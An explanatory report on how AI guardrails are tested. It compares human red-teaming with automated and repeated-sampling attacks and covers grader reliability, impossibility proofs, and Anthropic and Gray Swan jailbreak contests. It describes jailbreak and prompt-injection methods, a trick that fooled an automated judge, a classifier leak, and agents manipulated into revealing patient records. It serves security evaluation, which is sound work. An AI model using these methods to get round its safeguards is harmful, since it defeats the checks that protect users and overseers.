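# How well deployed AI guardrails withstand automated attack compared with human red-teaming

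## What guardrails are and how they are tested

AI guardrails are the measures that stop a deployed AI system from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which is known as refusal training. They also run safety classifiers, separate systems that read requests or answers and block the harmful ones, and they watch accounts for signs of abuse. The strictest guardrails cover a few fields where a good answer could contribute to severe harm, chiefly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

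Guardrails are necessary because a model that refuses a harmful request usually still has the ability to help with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Safety therefore depends heavily on how hard the guardrails are to bypass, which developers test by attacking their own systems or paying others to do so. They often report the result in hours of testing. For example, the same survey says one set of Anthropic's classifiers held out "across thousands of hours of human red teaming". However, attackers can also use programs that make attempts continuously.

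### One request, four layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. Defences vary by developer, but the request typically meets an input classifier, then the model's own refusal, then an output classifier, and eventually some form of account monitoring.

The input classifier comes first. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that, for two of Anthropic's current models, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If the cybersecurity classifier flags the ransomware request, the system runs it again on an older and less capable model. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered.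 The older model has its own safety systems and may block the request too. When a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the attempt without trying another model. Software developers who reach the model through its API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) get a response with a code for why it stopped, unless they have configured the switch themselves.

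Some input classifiers are much narrower. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for suspected child sexual abuse material that inspects only the images in a request, not the model's output.

If the ransomware request gets past the classifier, it reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse harmful requests in roughly two stages. They first show it examples of such requests with suitable refusals, and then reinforce the kinds of answer preferred by human raters or by other AI systems working from written principles. When this training works, the user sees an ordinary reply declining the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in an in-house set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other guardrails would have to catch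 the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

An output classifier reads the answer while the model is producing it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic still charges for the text already sent. Some developers also monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that use activations as fast and cheap to run, and says they may detect a harmful state even when the visible text looks innocent, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences with GPT-5.6.

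Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together to find behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. The user sees nothing at the time, but the company may later send a warning or close the account. Anthropic can also add hidden instructions that steer the model's reply, and OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it considers higher risk. Account monitoring should be more likely to detect ten thousand slight variations on a ransomware request than a single one, particularly if the developer uses batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts.

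Developers stack these layers so that one can catch what another misses. From outside, the layers can be hard to tell apart. In a billing guide for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic notes that a classifier block and a refusal by the model both reach the software developer under the label "refusal", with a separate field to identify the classifier. An attack on the public product tests the whole stack, so its results can differ a great deal from those of an attack on the model with its classifiers switched off, which tests only refusal training.

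Every layer also blocks some legitimate requests. These are called false positives, and developers accept some of them on purpose. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, classifiers meant for weapons-related requests could react to the strings of characters that programmers' version-control software assigns to each saved change. Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted users. OpenAI said before Astra's launch that it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted. A system that refused every request would pass any test of whether it gives harmful help, so a robustness figure means little without the false positive rate.

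### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Its effects can range from extracting a single answer of no practical use to getting the model's help across a whole field. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have rated as serious on the company's draft severity scale. The same jailbreak with the same result would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

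A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Breadth matters most here because an attacker who wants to do real damage usually needs help with several steps, and a method that works only once is not enough. There is no agreed threshold for "most". The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a method as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework for cyber jailbreaks, released in late 2026, gives its top mark for scope to a method that works without redesign across at least two unrelated categories of attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A method could meet either standard and fail the other, so differing definitions may account for part of the gap when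 two studies report different numbers of universal jailbreaks.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though safety reports often cover both. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where hostile instructions are placed in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling any AI assistant to recommend one brand of flour. A user who asked for a summary of the recipe may never learn why the flour was mentioned. Defending against prompt injection means keeping the model from obeying those instructions, rather than keeping it from helping its own user do something harmful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports progress on jailbreaks and on prompt injection as separate findings. Good results on one are weak evidence about the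 other. The evidence below on human and automated attacks is mostly about jailbreaks.

### Ways of testing a guardrail

The terms are easier to explain with a made-up example, a bookshop chatbot that may discuss any detective novel in stock but must never name the murderer.

The owner asks the staff to spend an afternoon trying to get the system to reveal a name. This is human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Next, the owner's niece writes a program that composes thousands of questions, sends them all, keeps the ones whose replies came closest to revealing a name, and builds the next batch from those. This is automated search, in which a program generates, tests and selects many attacks with little or no human steering.

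The owner could also download two hundred trick questions written years ago for other bookshops. Using them is a static test, because the attacks were written before anyone had seen this defence. If a tester notices that the chatbot doesn't reply when a question contains the word "murderer", and stops using the word, the attack is adaptive, meaning that it changes in response to the particular defence.

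All of these testers might have black-box access, meaning they see only the chatbot's replies. The programmer who built it has more access, since she can look up the score the classifier gave each question. Access is one part of an attack budget, which also includes the queries, money, time and skill an attacker is assumed to have. The staff had only an afternoon, while the niece's program could ask as many questions as she was willing to pay for.

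Both human and automated testing can be either fixed or adaptive, and all four combinations exist in practice. A person can spend a week replaying old attacks from a list, and whether a program adapts depends on how it was written. Human testing is often fixed and automated testing often adaptive, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) comes close to treating the two distinctions as one. It describes a shift from manually curated prompts to automated evaluation, and credits automation with making assessments adaptive.

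*Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking that the data company Scale AI retired in January 2025, tested every model with the same 1,000 prompts, all written by people. The company Gray Swan instead runs public competitions in which people look for new ways to get past current models' guardrails, and it reports a community of more than 23,000 (Gray Swan, 2026). OpenAI's automated testing of Astra replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still failed, and separately ran new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences, including methods that repeatedly revise an attack against the model being tested.

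| | Attacks fixed beforehand | Attacks that change with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Scale AI's 1,000 written prompts | Competitors in Gray Swan's public challenges |
| Programs | OpenAI's replays of known jailbreaks | The optimising methods in Mazeika and colleagues |

Some real tests fit more than one cell. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company tests new models with attacks from the competitions, so an attack that someone adapted to one model in a live contest is later reused as a fixed test on another. FAR.AI's test combined human and automated work from the start. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The random combinations needed no human steering, but they were not adaptive in the sense above because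 they were assembled by chance rather than in response to the model's replies.

A test can also use a fixed list of harmful requests without being static. HarmBench uses a fixed set of 510 harmful behaviours so that researchers can compare attacks, but attackers can vary how they try to elicit each behaviour. Scale AI's test is static because its list also fixed the wording of the attacks.

Srivastava and colleagues cite one system that generates its test questions during the test and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did. This difference between fixed and changing attacks also complicates comparisons between human and automated testing. If skilled testers who spend weeks adapting their attacks to a defence outperform a program that runs last year's list, the result mostly reflects the difference in adaptation. A fair comparison of people and programs lets both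 sides adapt, gives them the same access, and reports the resources each used. Comparing attack success rates, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, requires the same information about adaptation, access and resources.

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that companies relied on manual red-teaming, which scaled poorly. The Astra launch shows that at least one large developer now routinely runs automated attacks alongside human ones. It is still common to argue that a system is ready because human testers spent hours failing to break it. Whether a system that withstands human testers will also withstand automated search is an open empirical question. It might if both tend to find the same weaknesses, but it might not if a program's advantage comes from the number of things it can try.

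The other open question is whether developers are rewarded for the kind of robustness that would hold against a determined attacker. They respond to news stories, rankings, regulators' orders and other outside information that brings them praise, blame, customers or legal consequences. One such ranking is Gray Swan's tracker, whose public tables for chemical and biological misuse rank models by the chance that a single attempt breaks them. In November 2026, it put GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. Customers can easily compare those figures, but an attacker with a program would make thousands of attempts, and the ranking for one attempt does not settle how either model would fare over thousands.

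## What a passed test shows

Gray Swan's figure of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra describes one attempt, with attacks from one pool, on requests about chemical misuse. A different pool, list of requests or number of attempts would give a different figure. A claim that a guardrail is robust therefore needs to state which attacks it withstands, for which harmful requests, at what attack budget, and with what failure rate. For example, a developer might claim that an attacker with black-box access and 10,000 messages, using any method, will get harmful help on fewer than 1% of a published list of chemical-weapons requests. A test could disprove that claim, but not the bare claim that a system is robust, because the developer can answer any successful attack by saying that the claim never covered that method, request or budget.

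How well Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection depends on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's documentation. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

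Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that is undefined until researchers specify what counts as success, what mix of harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker can do. They liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. No medical journal would accept that, but they find equivalent comparisons in well-cited jailbreak studies. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a similar position from mathematical logic. When a rule forbids output because of its meaning or effect, they want policymakers to state what error rate the rule tolerates, and for what pattern of use and what adversary.

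### One attempt and many

The attack budget matters so much because small chances add up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

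If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% in 1,000 attempts, 63% in 10,000, and over 99.99% in 100,000. Testers who make 1,000 attempts will probably report that nothing got through, while a program that makes 100,000 attempts against the same guardrail will almost certainly get through.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose 1% of harmful requests succeed once in a hundred attempts, and the other 99% never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.0001. A thousand attempts on each request will succeed for nearly all of the weak 1%, and another 99,000 will add almost nothing. No more than 1% of requests can ever succeed, although the formula predicts near-certain success after 100,000 attempts.

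Attempts can also be copies of each other. If a model always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 suggests that the attempts differed.

Published success rates for repeated prompt injection attempts are lower than the formula predicts, by varying amounts. The table below uses the Opus 4.6 figures without safeguards, Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and figures for two later models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the rate the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate. The tests differed,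 so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

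The gap is small for ten or fifteen attempts and large for a hundred or more, as one would expect if some targets are much harder than others. For a given average success rate, differences between requests can only lower the share that an attacker breaks within k attempts, so the formula gives an upper limit. That limit no longer holds if a program uses each failure to write a better next attempt, because p then rises during the search and the formula can underestimate the share broken.

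### What a run of failures can rule out

The formula can also be used to find the highest success rate that is still plausible after a test finds nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a success, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate.

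After 200 failed attacks and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.5%. This bound would apply to the Opus 4.6 coding result if its 200 attempts were independent trials. But at a rate of 1.5%, an attacker with 200 attempts of the same kind would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5%, testers need nearly sixty times as many trials as the attacker has attempts. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that means almost 600,000 failed attacks without a success.

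A passed test puts a bound on the success rate only for attacks drawn from the same source, and in the same way, as those in the test. If 3,000 jailbreaks picked at random from a large archive of old ones all fail, the success rate for that archive is probably below 0.1%, but the result puts no bound on the success rate of new jailbreaks.

Hours of human testing are even harder to interpret because an hour doesn't contain a fixed number of independent trials. The bookshop staff might spend twenty person-hours on their chatbot and send it 400 questions, most of them rewordings of a dozen ideas. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.75% if every question counts as a trial, but over 20% if only the ideas count. The number of hours can't be used to decide which count is right, and neither bound covers a customer with ideas that never occurred to the staff. The thousands of hours that people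 spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers are evidence of serious effort, but they can't be converted into a failure rate.

The rule doesn't apply to a search for the worst case either, even though the attempts are easy to count. The niece's program keeps returning to whatever nearly worked, so its questions are deliberately unrepresentative. If it gets a murderer's name, the owner knows there is a way through, but not how often ordinary questions would find it. If it fails after a million questions, the owner knows that this program fails with this many questions. The bound of three in a million doesn't follow, because another program might immediately try an input that this one would never reach.

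For the same reason, a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a guardrail will withstand attack. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss from attackers depends on how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does, regardless of the guardrail's average error. If a filter misses one harmful answer in a million, an attacker who finds that answer can get it through every time.

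### Repeated sampling, 2024 to 2026

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows with the number of attempts. They sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 versions of each, and stopped when one worked. The models they attacked are long out of date, but the pattern is still worth knowing. The success rate after N attempts came close to a power law:

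−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

This curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope b was similar for many of the models, but the constant a, which sets the starting point, varied widely. Because the pattern was regular, the researchers could fit the curve to 1,000 attempts per request and forecast the results of up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts tended to be too low when the final success rate was high. When they resent requests unchanged, success grew much more slowly, as one would expect if the results of identical requests are closely correlated.

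*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used 159 requests from HarmBench. It tested three automated attacks on two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with two graders. After 1,000 attempts per request, the success rate was between 72% and 100% for all twelve combinations of attack, model and grader.

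Feng and colleagues then tested the obvious forecasting method, which tries each request 100 times, uses the share of successes as its p, and puts that p into the k-attempt formula. For 1,000 attempts, this method missed by 12 points on average, and its average forecast was never too high. The error comes from requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts. The method gives them a p of zero and so predicts that they will never succeed, although the rule of three allows a rate of up to 3%. For example, a request that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

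Their own method assumes that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and it cut the average error to 1.7 points. Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model, the grader and the list of requests. With an α of 0.4, making ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken.

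Biroli (2026) disputes the clean power law in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing from tests of five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. Extremely hard requests are rarer in Biroli's statistical model than under a beta distribution, so the share of requests that remain unbroken eventually falls faster than a power law predicts. If that is right, extending the power law to very large numbers of attempts makes a system look safer than it is. Biroli also counts repeats of one altered request, which all have the same odds of success, separately from new versions, which each have their own odds. The statistical model used at most 100 versions of each request to predict results at 10,000.

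The dispute over the curve matters most for forecasts far beyond the tested range. All three studies find that, for attacks that don't adapt after failures, success keeps growing with the budget. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that refine each attempt based on the last.

### Three measures and their graders

The attack success rate is the most common measure and the easiest to misread. It can be calculated per attempt or per request. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on each request, the rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per request. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a one-shot rate and a rate that scores only the best of many responses. Which of two attacks does better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random alteration did worse than a trained attack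 model on the first attempt, overtook it by the fifteenth, and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

A second measure is the number of universal jailbreaks found. This number depends on the threshold for "universal", whether close variants count as separate methods, and how hard the testers looked, so finding none in a short search is weak evidence that none exist.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated program found 47 validated weaknesses of various kinds, while manual experts found 12 on the same model with the same number of queries. Without equal query limits, the comparison would be meaningless. It still depends on the study's automatic detector, which has a reported accuracy of 89%, and the weaknesses counted need not be universal jailbreaks.

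The third measure, the effort and resources needed for the first success, bears most directly on whether a guardrail deters anyone. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a success rate of 0.0001 implies an average of 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues measured a related quantity in three of their combinations: the attempts per request needed to break 95% of the requests, which ranged from 223 to 484. A full estimate would also include the attacker's working time, any special skill or access, and replacements for accounts that the developer closes.

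The average number of queries needed to break a guardrail can leave out the strongest part of the defence, the requests that never broke. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports the median number of queries to the first success only for requests that broke at least once. If a guardrail made 90% of requests unbreakable and left the rest easy to break, that median would make it look weak, so the share of requests that never broke has to be reported with the median.

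All three measures depend on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have another AI model, the grader, judge them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked several graders against human votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. When three general chat models flagged an answer, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

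High overall agreement can hide a grader's failure to spot harmful answers, because a grader that labels everything harmless is still right about every refusal. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), graders run on a single graphics card agreed with leading models on 67% to 83% of answers. Yet the small graders reported an attack success rate of 1.0% on a set of answers for which the comparison figure was 24.8%. They had mostly mistaken compliance for evasion.

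Graders' false alarms are a particular problem for repeated sampling. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, 1,000 attempts against a perfect guardrail have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found that repeated sampling gained much of its apparent success this way, and that graders performed only slightly better than chance on average. The audit covered only answers that one automated grader had already flagged, so its sample was skewed towards difficult cases. Hughes and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked every flagged answer by hand.

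An inaccurate grader can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Counting a failed attack as a success makes the first success appear to take less effort than it did, and missing a success makes it appear to take more. Grading errors can also abruptly change the count of universal jailbreaks, because a method counts as universal only if its success rate reaches a threshold. If a method works on 90% of requests but the grader misses a third of its successes, its measured rate is 60%, and a 75% threshold would exclude it.

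Researchers who use human judges still have to choose what counts as a harmful answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers if they contained relevant information. Counting only correct and usable help would probably give fewer successful attacks for the same set of answers.

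### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no guardrail can be free of failures. NIST presented the paper as a proof that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it.

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev begins with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The guardrails form a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. The argument also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts, and Vassilev argues that these exist because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.

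The next step of the proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n." Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, and then print that prompt. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n down takes only about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n. If the checker ever confirmed the statement for such an n, the program would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

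The theorem limits what the checker can prove, but it doesn't show that some prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints a message, and a filter can block a message without knowing that length. Vassilev moves directly from the theorem to the claim about evasion, and that step needs its own argument. Taken literally, the claim also has a counterexample. A guardrail that blocks everything lets nothing forbidden through, as Amer and colleagues note.

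Narrower results have firmer support. Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any finite string of text. They prove that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules, including a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action when run. A guardrail that blocks everything forbidden under such a rule must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a parallel result, and adds that a finite list of banned programs always misses some dangerous ones because there are infinitely many. This last point is probably the nearest sound version of the popular claim, and it applies to fixed lists rather than to guardrails in general.

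Real systems limit length, which further weakens the impossibility result. Vassilev offers a second theorem for finite prompts. In one branch of its proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false. The paper counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker fails to confirm that statement, but a checker should not confirm a false statement. Amer and colleagues, who study outputs rather than prompts, show that a perfect guardrail exists in principle for any fixed maximum length, because the forbidden outputs then form a finite set, though finding or running it might be hopelessly impractical.

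Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct as stated, it would not show how long an attacker would need. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but at one try per second, trying every combination would take under three hours on a four-digit lock and more than 30,000 years on a twelve-digit one. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show how to find the input, and Amer and colleagues say that their results determine neither the likelihood nor the cost of a successful attack. The practical advice NIST draws from the paper is therefore about cost. Vassilev wants developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one they find and prepare to recover quickly from those they miss, until finding another costs more than attackers can afford.

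## What human red-teaming measures

How hard it is to find an attack depends partly on who is looking. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the murderer in any of the shop's novels. A person who has read one of them and knows that the murderer is a poisoner can ask which character would make the worst dinner host. The question contains no suspicious words, and it works only because the person understands what the answer would give away. People can also keep a conversation going for an hour, notice something odd in how a system refuses, and come back the next day with an attack that nobody has tried.

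Human red-teamers can also use their understanding of a task to exploit the test itself. In a 2025 contest on Gray Swan's platform, one task was to make a model write in French, which its instructions forbade. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that one participant asked the model to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the output was long enough and close enough to French to satisfy the automated judge.

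Time is the most obvious limit on human testers. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active testers in its 2024 contest spent an average of about 26 hours each over two months. A program can work that long in just over a day. People probably repeat themselves more as they tire, and most write readable sentences, so they are unlikely to try the strings of apparent nonsense that a program can test as easily as any other input.

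People also reuse attacks that work, so they make more attempts than they have distinct ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* groups successful attacks with nearly identical wording, and some of these groups had worked on at least five tasks and two models. With small changes, one template worked on 58% of the tasks against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on 33% against models from Cohere and Meta. Some participants may have copied templates from each other while others reused their own.

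### Anthropic's two contests

Anthropic has held two large contests to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

The first contest was an invitation-only bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The second was a demonstration open to anyone, and a web post by Anthropic, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives its results. The figures from the two are easy to mix up because both contests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took thousands of hours of people's time.

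| | Invited bug bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) | Over 10,000 in total, about 3,700 of them from the 339 |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 for the first to pass every question and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid in total |
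| Target questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Pass rule | One jailbreak gets at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, on all ten questions | An automated grader accepts the answers to all eight questions as detailed; a universal jailbreak must do this with one strategy |
| Result | Nobody passed | Four entrants passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

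Participants in the bug bounty submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of the estimated range, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate relies on self-reported hours and may be too high.

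The prototype classifiers that achieved this refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which the researchers call impractical. The contest shows that a very strict guardrail can withstand attacks by a few hundred capable people, but it doesn't show that a guardrail customers would tolerate can do the same.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The researchers traced it to a deployment mistake that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so they didn't count the report. This is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but it leaves out a failure that an attacker could have exploited.

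Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some answers gained points for their length, and others responded to questions that participants had softened until the answers were no longer very useful. Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random 10% of the contest's prompts against several versions of the system. Even a model without safety training gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided nearly all of the protection against these prompts.

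The choice of questions also affected the result. Over 30 reports passed the easiest question, but only four passed the hardest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest, someone might well have won.

Counting people gives a clearer result than counting hours. None of the 183 active participants passed. If they were independent draws from a larger pool of people whom Anthropic would have been willing to invite, then by the rule of three, probably less than about 1.6% of that pool would pass under the same conditions. A pool of 10,000 could still contain around 160 people who would succeed. The bound is looser if participants shared methods, because they were then not fully independent.

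The public demonstration reached a much larger pool. Most accounts say that participants spent about 3,700 hours on over 300,000 chats, that four people answered all eight questions, and that one of them found a universal jailbreak. These figures match the main text of Anthropic's post, but according to a footnote, the hours and chats cover only the 339 users who passed at least one question. All 13,960 users had more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic says it filtered the figures to show how the system did against people with jailbreaking experience. But it identified these people by their success, which raises the apparent share who answered all eight questions from 0.03% (four of 13,960) to 1.2% (four of 339). "Four people" is also slightly wrong, because the entrant with the universal jailbreak was a team of two.

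Four entrants passed all eight questions in Anthropic's seven-day contest, all of them in the last two days, so a five-day contest would have ended with no successful entrants. One of the four used a method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic considered another's method borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the user had to supply parts of the final answer. The other two used methods that did not meet the definition.

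Anthropic argues that attackers had an easier task in the demonstration than they would in real life. They learned quickly from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are reasonable, although a real attacker would also have more than a week.

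Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bug bounty counted only a universal jailbreak as a defeat, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with non-experts, who need help at almost every step. Their simple model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten independent steps is 0.6%. By the same arithmetic, an expert who needs help with only two steps has a 36% chance. Universal jailbreaks are a sensible measure of the danger from non-experts, but Willison's objection holds for attackers who already know most of what they need.

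An automated attack later succeeded against the same classifiers. Anthropic has since redesigned them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming the new version, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

### The 2025 agent competition

Anthropic's contests each tested one company's system. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that covered 22 models from several developers. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The models acted as agents, meaning that they could use tools, in this case simulated ones such as an email account or a database of patients. In each of 44 scenarios, participants tried to make the agent break a rule, for instance by getting an AI medical clerk to reveal another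 patient's records.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) reports attack success rates from 1.47% of chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The lowest rate for a model from another named developer was 2.41%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 2.50%, but it was added late and had only about 14,000 chats, compared with about 110,000 for the Claude model with the lowest rate.

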